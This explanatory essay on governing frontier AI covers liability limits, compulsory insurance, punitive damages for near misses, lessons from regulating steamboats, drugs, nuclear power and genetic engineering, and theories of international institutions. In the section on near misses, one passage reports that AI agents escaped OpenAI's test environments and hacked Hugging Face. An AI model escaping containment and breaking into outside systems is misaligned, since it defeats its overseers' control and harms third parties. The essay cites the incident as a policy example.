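
### How damages can prevent harm

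Even when no court will stop a company beforehand, the prospect of paying damages can make it more careful. Under Judge Learned Hand's classic 1947 formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a $2 million safety test would reduce the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point. The test would prevent $5 million in losses on average, so a company that expects to pay for the loss will run it.

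No official has to know that the test exists. The company usually understands its model better than anyone else, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge. This is an advantage over rules that legislators or agencies have to write.

Damages deter less when victims cannot trace the harm, or when managers expect to have left before anyone sues. They also fail when the loss is larger than the company can pay. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Ignoring legal costs, and assuming that victims always win, a company's expected payment is

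probability of the loss × the loss or the company's assets, whichever is smaller.

The table applies this to a company worth $100 billion that runs a 1% risk of causing a loss each year.

| Size of the loss | Expected harm per year | Expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
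| $5 trillion | $50 billion | $1 billion |

If the possible loss is $1 trillion, the company's expected payment is $1 billion instead of $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $3 billion a year on a precaution that removed the risk, although the public would gain $10 billion. It also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller unless it can bring the loss below $100 billion. Shavell added that such a company will do too much of the dangerous activity because other people bear most of the cost.

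The largest AI developers are worth far more than $100 billion, but much of that value reflects investors' hopes for future profits and could vanish in the same disaster that created the claims.

### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to make developers buy insurance, as most countries do with drivers. If the company in the example had to carry $1 trillion of cover, a fair premium would be about $10 billion a year, and the company would again bear the full cost of the risk. Insurers would charge less for safer models, so they would have a reason to inspect the models they cover.

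Insurers would first have to be willing to sell the cover. They normally set prices from records of past losses, and there are no such records for AI catastrophes. One disaster could also affect so many policyholders that premiums from the others would not be enough to pay the claims. According to the non-profits' complaint, Anthropic acknowledged in the filing for its stock market launch that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

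If that is right, requiring full insurance cover would amount to a ban. A legislature could require a smaller amount, which would give developers more reason to prevent moderate accidents. It could also have the government bear the largest losses, as the United States in effect does by capping liability for nuclear accidents. With a government guarantee, developers no longer pay for the worst risks, so somebody has to regulate those risks directly.

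### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts collect some of the damages for a possible AI catastrophe in advance. They would do this by awarding punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could have been far worse. These damages normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that condition. He would also hold developers strictly liable for certain dangers and make them carry insurance.

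Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, an expected loss of $1 billion. Suppose the same defect has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a small accident that the developer can pay for. A court could add $10 billion to the compensation for the small accident. The developer would then expect to pay a tenth of that, or $1 billion, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe.

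A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and lowering the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would cut the award from $10 billion to $1 billion. The award might also be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. Weil's defenders can point to an earlier case, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But a $10 billion award for a small accident would have a much higher ratio than the 526 to 1 in *TXO*.

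Developers would also have a strong motive to hide their near misses, and victims might not sue. The July escape from OpenAI's test environments is close to the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, since a similar failure with a more capable system could do far more damage. But Hugging Face, the company that the agents hacked, would have to sue OpenAI, and it might prefer a quiet settlement. Most seriously, the first major failure might be the catastrophe itself, so Weil's proposal works best for dangers that give some warning.

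### The Dutch climate ruling

Dutch courts have gone further in acting on future harm. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, and 886 citizens sued the Dutch state in 2013. A court in The Hague ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019. The country narrowly met the target, partly because of the pandemic.

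Urgenda could bring the case because Dutch law let a foundation sue for the general interest, including the interests of people not yet born, without needing an injured member. Dutch judges can also apply the European Convention on Human Rights directly. The Supreme Court read the rights to life and to private and family life as requiring the state to act against a real and serious danger, even one that might be decades away.

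It also helped that the government accepted the climate science and had itself planned a 30% cut until 2011. International reports gave a range of 25% to 40% for rich countries, and the judges chose the lowest figure, 25%. They left politicians to decide how to reach the target, so the court did not have to redesign the energy system.

European plaintiffs could argue that their governments have a similar duty to regulate frontier AI. The plaintiffs would struggle to say what a court should order, because researchers have not agreed on a figure for how much AI capability is too much.

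Suing companies is even harder. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, but an appeals court overturned the order in November 2024. The appeals court agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single company should cut them. It also doubted that reducing Shell's fuel sales would help if other companies sold the fuel instead. Both objections also apply to a freeze on five AI developers.

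American courts have mostly refused to go as far as the Dutch. A federal appeals court dismissed a climate case by 21 young people in 2020, holding that any remedy would require decisions that belong to the elected branches. But Montana's Supreme Court ruled for young plaintiffs in 2024 because the state's constitution guarantees a "clean and healthful environment". A legislature that wanted judges to act on AI risk could likewise give them a specific duty to enforce, such as keeping agents contained during testing, and let the public sue over it. However, only the state's attorney general can enforce California's 2025 frontier law.

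## How countries governed steam, medicines, nuclear power and genetic engineering

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to know whether they work. Regulation of steamboats, medicines, nuclear power and genetic engineering has a longer record, and in each case few of the legislators and judges involved understood the technology. Most of the evidence below is American.

### Exploding steamboats

Steamboats transformed travel on American rivers in the early nineteenth century, but their boilers sometimes exploded. In 1824 an explosion on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour. A member of Congress proposed an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers, but the resulting bill did not pass. Six years later an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the House told the Treasury secretary to investigate.

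The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the practical sciences, to find out why boilers exploded. This was probably the first federal research grant, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). Between 1831 and 1836 the institute's team ran experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the popular belief that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure.

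Better knowledge did not quickly produce a good law. A bill for federal inspections failed in 1832. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* in July 1838, less than three months after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and boat owners paid them $5 for each inspection. The act did not explain how to test a boiler, and many inspectors took only a quick look, which could not reveal weak metal.

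The 1838 act also relied on lawsuits. If a boiler exploded, the court would presume the owner negligent unless the owner proved otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid. Shavell analysed this problem a century and a half later.

Congress's 1852 steamboat act was much stricter. Inspectors had to test each high-pressure boiler with cold water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure, so a boiler rated at 110 pounds per square inch had to withstand 165. They also licensed pilots and engineers. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors for their knowledge of steam, and they met at least once a year to set rules for the local inspectors. Congress had in effect created an expert agency. Steamboat owners on the western rivers supported much of the act because they wanted the government to pay for inspections. They also persuaded Congress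 to drop the presumption of negligence.

Langlois and colleagues measured the effect of both acts by comparing explosions on the western rivers with the number of miles that passengers and crew travelled. The 1838 act had no measurable effect, but the 1852 act apparently had a large one, since their figures imply 16 explosions in 1852 and five in 1853. They also used the trend before 1852 to project the explosion rate without the new law. The actual rate was 77% below the projection in 1853 and 42% below it in 1860.

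The gap narrowed because steamboats were becoming safer anyway. Explosions per mile travelled fell by about 90% between 1825 and 1852, as mechanics improved the machinery and owners installed pumps that kept water flowing while a boat was docked. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federally funded research may have done more for safety than regulation did. However, they found no significant break in the trend when they tested for one at 1848 or 1850, so the law probably caused much of the sudden improvement after 1852.

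An engineer soon complained in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that a new administration had replaced some of the best supervising inspectors with people who knew nothing about the work. In two districts, he wrote, neither inspector was said to be able to stop a steamboat's engines. Bernhardt (2008), *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, covers the revolt by steamboat engineers after the Treasury introduced a controversial safety device. Congress had delegated the technical decisions to officials, but people with practical experience did not always agree with those decisions.

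### Poisoned medicine

The American drug law of 1906 did not require companies to test medicines for safety. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an effective drug for infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison used as antifreeze. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell, then sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

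Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the rest of the medicine, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. They recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. Selling a poisonous medicine was legal, but the FDA could seize this one because the company had labeled it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it.

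A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for years. After the deaths, legislators strengthened its drug provisions and passed it in June 1938. Companies now had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA did not act on an application within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in many countries. She was a doctor and pharmacologist who had studied how drugs pass from a pregnant woman to a fetus. She thought the safety evidence was closer to testimonials than to science and returned the application within the 60-day limit. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It caused 8,000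 to 10,000 cases worldwide, according to the FDA historian John Swann in *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*.

This is a strong argument for delegation. No legislator could have examined the file as Kelsey did, and she could not have stopped the drug without the law Congress passed in 1938. But while the application was pending, the company gave thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for research, and some 15,000 to 20,000 patients received it. About ten American babies were born with defects as a result, and about seven more after their parents obtained the drug abroad.

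Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought prices were too high. Witnesses also told him that some drugs did not work. His bill was struggling until July 1962, when his staff leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post. Congress passed the amended bill unanimously that October, with provisions that the FDA had drafted, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Companies now had to wait for the agency's approval and prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but the scandal won votes for a reform that legislators had been preparing for other reasons.

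The economist Sam Peltzman, however, estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more by going without new treatments than they gained by avoiding useless ones. Other researchers disputed how much of the decline the law had caused, but his objection still matters because people who die waiting for a treatment are harder to count than people who die from a poison.

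Other countries reacted at different speeds. Britain set up a voluntary system for reviewing new drugs within about two years of thalidomide's withdrawal and passed a full statute in 1968. West Germany, where the drug was invented and did the most damage, passed no statute requiring proof of safety and effectiveness until 1976. A criminal trial of the manufacturer's managers did not begin there until 1968, and it ended without a verdict in 1970 after the company agreed to pay the victims 100 million marks.

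### The atomic committee

Congress acted much earlier on nuclear power. In 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, it put the technology under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee is the best historical test of whether Congress can govern a technology well when its members understand it, and the closest precedent for the joint AI committee Van Hollen has proposed.

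Nine senators and nine representatives sat on the committee. Service did not count against the usual limits on committee assignments, so members stayed for years and learned the subject. The committee employed about 20 people, while most other committees were limited to four professional and six clerical staff. By law, the commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee also handled every bill on atomic energy, and from 1951 some of the commission's decisions had to wait 30 days so that the committee could object.

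The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes how Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the country had. He found out after joining the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1971. The joint committee's power depended partly on this secrecy, because other members of Congress rarely knew enough to disagree. When the committee was united, Congress almost always followed it, even against the president's wishes.

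The committee was knowledgeable but not cautious. Its members shared a belief in nuclear power, and two scholars who studied the committee in 1961 thought the country would have invested substantially less in the technology without it. The commission was supposed to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics argued that neither body took safety seriously enough, and in 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress split up the commission in 1974, giving its regulatory work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

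The accusation has to be weighed against what Congress wanted. In the 1940s and 1950s most of its members wanted more nuclear weapons and then more nuclear power, and the committee was good at getting both. Its failure was to adjust slowly when public concern shifted to accidents and waste, because it was a closed group of enthusiasts. An AI committee could develop the same fault if its members joined because they admired the technology and heard mostly from the companies that make it. Public hearings, limited terms and an agency with no duty to promote AI would reduce this risk.

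### Capped liability

Private companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. A study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated in 1957 that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which originally limited the industry's liability to $560 million, most of which the government guaranteed.

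The industry now pays for much more. As Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains, each plant site must carry $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more, every large reactor in the country owes up to $158 million, whoever was at fault. With 95 reactors, the compensation available is

$500 million + (95 × $158 million) ≈ $15.5 billion.

A surcharge can raise this to about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for damage above that amount. After a severe radioactive release, owners must give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

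Supporters say the system guarantees compensation that ordinary lawsuits might not provide, while opponents call it a subsidy. American experience cannot settle the argument, because no accident has exhausted even the ordinary insurance. Claims from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 came to about $71 million in current dollars. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be limited to $47.8 billion.

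AI developers could share liability as reactor owners do, which would give each of them a financial interest in the others' safety. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so each would have to owe far more than a reactor owner does. A cap on liability would also make damages less of a deterrent. Congress could accept that for nuclear power partly because the NRC licenses and inspects every plant, but frontier AI has no similar regulator in the United States.

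### When judges deferred

Courts first made nuclear regulators more careful. Congress had passed a law requiring federal agencies to consider environmental effects, but the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing boards refused to examine most of them. In 1971 a federal appeals court struck down the commission's rules in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which forced the commission to carry out extensive environmental reviews. The judges could tell, without knowing how to design a reactor, that the commission had ignored part of the law.

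The Supreme Court later limited this kind of intervention in *Vermont Yankee* (1978). An environmental group had challenged how the commission assessed the effects of nuclear waste, and an appeals court had found the commission's procedures inadequate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that judges generally cannot make an agency follow procedures that the law does not require, such as letting opponents cross-examine its experts.

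The same litigation returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored waste would release no radioactivity, and the Court upheld that assumption by eight votes to none. It wrote that a court reviewing predictions "at the frontiers of science" must generally be "at its most deferential" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*). Hammond's *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* (2024) connects this deference to the relative competence of courts and agencies on technical questions. *Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of statutes, so an AI agency's predictions about what a model might do could still receive this deference.

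*Environmental Decisionmaking*, a law article that uses the *Vermont Yankee* litigation as an example, criticises such extreme deference. It argues that officials mix technical judgements with ethical choices when they decide how much proof of safety to demand. The history of nuclear waste supports this. The United States still has no permanent repository for the waste from its power plants, so the NRC's assumption was partly a decision to build plants first and trust that somebody would work out how to dispose of the waste later. Experts could estimate how well a repository would work, but they had no special authority to decide whether future generations should bear the risk.

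Specialist agencies can also be slow to change. The NRC developed much of its licensing system around large water-cooled reactors. In 2024 Congress called for more efficient licensing, and the agency has since issued new regulations and proposed others for advanced reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

### Genetic engineering without a disaster

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to take genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters and insert them into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until somebody had assessed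 the risks. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed that a few experiments were too dangerous to do.

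The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Universities that broke them could lose their grants. Private companies did not have to follow them, though most said they would. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the next few years as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, but none passed.

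When Harvard planned a high-security laboratory for genetic engineering in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a pause and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field. They listened to scientists on both sides for several months, then recommended letting the research continue with some extra safeguards. The city made their recommendations law in 1977. This is only one case, but it suggests that people without technical training can make a sensible decision about a new technology if they have enough time and hear from experts who disagree.

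Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, created a bacterium that could break down oil, but the US Patent Office refused to patent a living thing. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four, because the patent statute covered anything new that people had made. Opponents had warned that genetic research might spread disease and damage the environment. Chief Justice Warren Burger answered that the Court was "without competence to entertain these arguments" and that Congress should consider them.

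The Court was bound to influence policy, however, because refusing the patent would have discouraged investment in biotechnology and granting it encouraged that investment. The dissenting justices thought Congress should have made this choice. Congress could have reversed the ruling but never did, so the biotechnology industry developed partly on the basis of a decision about the wording of a patent law. The AI copyright cases may have a similar effect if Congress does not legislate.

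Judges intervened more directly in 1984, when a federal court stopped the first outdoor test of genetically engineered bacteria, which were designed to protect crops from frost. An appeals court agreed the following year that the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental risks. As with the Calvert Cliffs plant, the judges could act before any harm occurred because a statute required an agency to study the risk.

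### The four histories compared

The table counts the years from the first serious public alarm or federal bill. Choosing that date and deciding when a rule began to work both take some judgement.

| | Steamboats | Medicines | Nuclear power | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or fear | Boiler explosions | Poisoning in 1937, then birth defects | Atomic weapons, then reactor accidents and waste | Escape of dangerous microbes |
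| Years until a working rule | 28 (1824–1852) | 5 for safety (1933–1938), 24 more for effectiveness | 1 for government control (1945–1946), 28 more for a separate safety regulator | 2 (1974–1976) |
| Who held the expertise | Engineers, the Franklin Institute, later federal inspectors | Drug companies, doctors and the FDA | The Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Committee | University biologists, mostly with public funding |
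| What courts did | Appointed the first inspectors and heard few lawsuits | Ordered seizures for mislabelling | Required environmental reviews, then deferred to the NRC | Allowed patents and stopped an outdoor test |

Congress delegated oversight of steamboats and medicines only after disasters. The FDA writes in its own history that 1938 was "neither the first nor the last time" a public health bill passed only after a disaster. The delay came mainly from a lack of votes, and legislators' ignorance explains little of it. The Franklin Institute had finished its experiments two years before the weak act of 1838, and Congress had been considering a new drug law for about four years when Massengill shipped its elixir.

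Laws passed after a disaster were better when someone had prepared for them. Kefauver had held hearings for three years and had the FDA's help with drafting, whereas Congress in 1838 required steamboat inspections without a proper test. The frontier AI bills of 2026 may therefore be useful even if none of them passes soon, because a future Congress that suddenly wants to act could start from them. Legislators can also sometimes learn from a disaster that happened mostly abroad, as they did with thalidomide, which caused few cases in the United States compared with other countries.

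Nuclear power fits the pattern less well. Congress took control of the technology after seeing what an atomic bomb could do, but it capped the nuclear industry's liability and broke up the Atomic Energy Commission before any major accident at an American power plant.

Genetic engineering is the clearest exception, since experts acted before any known injury and Congress never passed a general law. But it does not prove that experts can be trusted to govern themselves, because the early experiments turned out much less dangerous than many people had feared, and weaker rules might have worked equally well. The organisers at Asilomar also kept the discussion mostly to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Biologists were well placed to set safety rules, but the public had an equal claim to be heard on those other questions.

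### Why AI is harder

AI changes faster than any of these technologies did. The basic design of the western steamboat's engine had settled by the end of the 1830s, so Congress could specify the thickness of boiler plates in 1852 and expect the number to stay useful. A compute threshold for AI can become outdated in two years. Congress is not yet late compared with how long it took to regulate steamboats, but AI changed more in the four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than the steamboat did in several decades.

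Private companies also hold much more of the expertise in AI. The Franklin Institute could build boilers and blow them up, but outsiders usually need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased AI model. The government employed or funded most of the leading nuclear scientists and biologists, and the NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw grants. Frontier AI developers do not need government grants. Berg and his colleagues lost some time and perhaps some credit for discoveries when they paused their research, whereas an AI company that pauses alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals.

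Broad-scope AI is also harder to define in law than a boiler, a medicine or a reactor, because it has so many uses. Genetic engineering is a closer comparison, since people use it in medicine, farming and industry. In 1986 the White House divided its products among the FDA, the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency under existing laws. This worked fairly well because a drug and a crop are different products, even when the same technique produces both. Dividing up the uses of broad-scope AI this way would leave nobody responsible for the underlying model.

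AI's harms may also be harder to notice. Everyone nearby knew when a boiler exploded, and doctors traced the poisoned elixir within weeks. Thalidomide was on sale for about four years before anyone established that it caused birth defects, even though the defects were severe and very unusual. If AI systems gradually made people worse at their jobs or slightly biased many loan decisions, there might be no single event to prompt legislators to act.

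### The missing failures

A sceptic could object that these four technologies are a biased sample, because historians and regulators like to tell stories in which a government eventually found an answer. A survey of successes will make legislatures, agencies and courts look more capable than they are.

Such a survey leaves out cases like leaded petrol. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive. The US government called a conference of experts, and in 1926 a committee found no good grounds for a ban. Scientists paid by the industry dominated research on the subject for the next four decades. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. There had been a disaster, an expert inquiry and plenty of time, but the companies that sold the product also controlled most of the knowledge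 about it. AI is more like this case than like genetic engineering in the 1970s.

The sample may also be biased in the other direction. If heavy regulation prevented a useful technology from developing, few people would remember it as a case. Peltzman's missing drugs are an example.

Most importantly, every country in these histories survived its mistakes. Congress could replace the 1838 steamboat act after it failed because no boiler explosion had by then killed more than a few hundred people. These histories therefore provide little evidence of how institutions would cope with a technology whose first disaster might be too large to recover from.

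## Why international bodies are thought weak

No government can make AI safer on its own, because AI's effects cross borders and a country that slows its own developers may fall behind one that doesn't. Congress could act alone on steamboat safety because the boats ran on American rivers. International bodies exist to deal with problems that no country can solve alone, but critics often dismiss them as weak, by which they can mean several things.

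### What "weak" can mean

The most basic complaint about international bodies is that nobody can legally bind a state without its consent, as Chayes and Chayes explain in *On Compliance* (1993). Congress can regulate a company that objects, but a state that dislikes a treaty can refuse to sign it, and a state that has joined can often withdraw. International courts generally hear a dispute only if the states involved have agreed to let them.

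An international body may lack money, staff, access to the places it needs to check, or any way to penalize states that break their promises. States may also promise little more than they would have done anyway.

| Weakness | Where it is marked | Where it is less marked |
|---|---|---|
| No power to bind without consent | UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are mostly recommendations | UN Security Council, which can bind every member unless a permanent member uses its veto |
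| Little money or staff | UN human rights committees, made up of part-time experts without salaries | International Monetary Fund (IMF), which can lend about $1 trillion |
| No access to check | Most human rights treaties, under which states report on themselves | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors visit nuclear sites |
| No penalty | International Labour Organization, which relies mainly on advice and criticism | World Trade Organization (WTO), which can authorise trade retaliation |
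| Shallow commitments | Paris climate agreement, which lets each country choose its own target | European Union, whose law overrides national law |

A body can be weak in one of these ways and strong in another. The IMF's board can interpret the fund's founding agreement, and it used that power to decide that loans could come with economic conditions. When a government needs a loan, the IMF can therefore press it to cut spending, but the IMF has much less influence over rich countries that don't borrow. The United States alone has enough votes to block the IMF's most important decisions.

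States can also agree in advance to be bound by votes they lose. Chayes and Chayes note that the UN's civil aviation body can adopt technical rules that bind even members that voted against them, though states often have a right to opt out.

The weaknesses that matter depend on what an international body is meant to do. A body that summarised AI research for governments would need good staff and little else. A body that enforced a limit on AI training would need access to data centres and a way to penalise violations.

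### Power and self-interest

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, think better staff or rules would make little difference. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, starts from a world with no government above states. Every state has some ability to hurt the others, none can be certain of another's intentions, and each wants above all to survive. States therefore compare their strength with their rivals', and may turn down an agreement that benefits everyone if it benefits a rival more. Mearsheimer accepts that states often cooperate, but he thinks institutions reflect the calculations of the great powers and matter "only on the margins".

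The recent history of the WTO supports him. The United States helped create the WTO's appeals body but came to dislike its rulings. It blocked the appointment of new judges until too few remained to hear cases in December 2019.

The political scientist John Ruggie replied that American policymakers after the Second World War wanted to build international institutions as well as maintain the balance of power. They supported the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and realists of the time consistently opposed them. This is good evidence that a powerful country's leaders thought institutions were useful, but weaker evidence that the institutions kept the peace.

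Mearsheimer was writing about war, so his argument applies much more strongly to a limit on models with military uses than to matters that don't threaten a state's survival, such as a common format for reporting AI incidents.

Robert Keohane agreed that states pursue their own interests but drew a more hopeful conclusion in *After Hegemony* (1984). Governments often miss out on useful deals because each deal is hard to negotiate and each side fears that the other will cheat. A lasting institution eases both problems by giving governments common rules, a regular place to bargain and information about who is keeping their promises.

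Much of this work relies on a game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by cheating, whatever the other player does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. They both cheat if they play only once, but if they expect to keep playing, each can punish cheating by refusing to cooperate later, so cooperation can last as long as they can tell who cheated. Xinyuan Dai complains that scholars who relied on this model made little effort to explain how institutions supply that information.

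Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal asked in 1998 why states set up organisations with offices and staff when a treaty alone might do. One answer was that centralisation saves effort. A hundred governments form 4,950 pairs, so reporting to one secretariat is much easier than reporting to every other government. Their other answer was independence. A government might refuse inspectors from a rival but admit them from a neutral body, and it may accept harsh loan conditions more readily from the IMF than from the US Treasury.

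If Keohane, Abbott and Snidal are right, many international bodies have little power because states created them for modest jobs, such as collecting reports, that do not require the right to punish anyone.

### International officials

International organisations do not always turn out as the states that designed them intended. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, argue that they are much more powerful than even Keohane's school believes, because they are bureaucracies whose officials gain authority from expertise, a reputation for neutrality and the power to classify problems. For example, the officials who decide whether someone counts as a refugee influence what governments owe that person.

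In *Rules for the World* (2004), Barnett and Finnemore warn that international organisations, like other bureaucracies, can become obsessed with their own rules. One of their cases is the genocide in Rwanda. In January 1994 the commander of the UN peacekeepers there wanted to seize hidden weapons, but headquarters refused because it thought this exceeded his mandate. The killing began in April. The officials were far from solely responsible, since the governments on the Security Council had little wish to intervene either. But the officials' rules about impartiality made it harder for them to see that staying impartial was the wrong response.

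An international AI body could gain influence by deciding which models count as dangerous, even if it could not penalise anyone. If its definition were wrong, the mistake could spread to every country that relied on it, and strengthening the body would make this problem worse.

### Why states break treaties

Chayes and Chayes think deliberate cheating on treaties is fairly rare. They say apparent breaches often come from unclear treaty language, a government's inability to do what it promised, or the time it takes to change an economy.

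The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty of the period, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their exports "voluntarily". The United States had imposed no official quota, so lawyers could argue about whether it had broken the treaty.

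A government's lack of capacity to carry out a treaty matters most when the treaty aims to change private behaviour. Any government can obey a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not testing, but one that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes new laws, inspectors and money. Most AI treaties would be of this second kind, because private companies build the leading models.

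Chayes and Chayes put little faith in sanctions, which are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They and like-minded scholars prefer clearer rules, technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and more openness about what each state is doing. If they are right, an AI body that cannot impose penalties could still achieve a good deal.

In "On Compliance," Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes admit that nobody can measure how well states comply with their international obligations in general. A researcher would have to decide, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Chayes and Chayes defend a general tendency to comply as a useful working assumption, and say the realist view is also an assumption.

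### High compliance with easy treaties

Compliance is whether states obey a treaty, and effectiveness is whether the treaty changes outcomes. Chayes and Chayes give an example of compliance without effectiveness. Members of the international whaling convention kept fully within their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, object more broadly that high compliance may not show that treaties change what states do. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, and counts few wrong notes in either. But orchestras that rehearse less may choose easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating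 one that they expect to break.

Downs and colleagues emphasize a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If a country already planned to cut its emissions by 10% and a treaty requires 12%, the treaty's depth for that country is two percentage points. The country may well comply without any threat of punishment, but that is weak evidence that it would obey a treaty requiring 40%.

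Downs and colleagues find that deeper commitments have tended to come with stronger enforcement. Under GATT, a country that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling against it. When governments agreed to much larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the WTO, where a ruling would take effect unless every member rejected it. Downs and colleagues doubt that states would have accepted the deeper cuts without this change.

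They also point to breaches that ambiguous rules or an inability to comply cannot explain. After the major naval powers agreed to limit their warships in the 1920s, one Japanese and one Italian cruiser each turned out to be 20% larger than announced. European subsidies for wheat flour and pasta broke GATT's rules because farm lobbies wanted them, and hardly anyone claimed to be confused about what other countries expected.

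This argument's weak point is that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements have lasted with little enforcement. They also think that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, although governments know less about how to cause such changes.

Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty may attract states already inclined to obey it and still constrain them later, when obeying becomes inconvenient. Proof that willing states are the ones that sign therefore doesn't show that the treaty has no effect.

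### When cheating pays

The dispute over enforcement becomes clearer with some arithmetic. In the simplest model, a state that cares only about costs and benefits will cheat if

gain from cheating > chance of detection × penalty.

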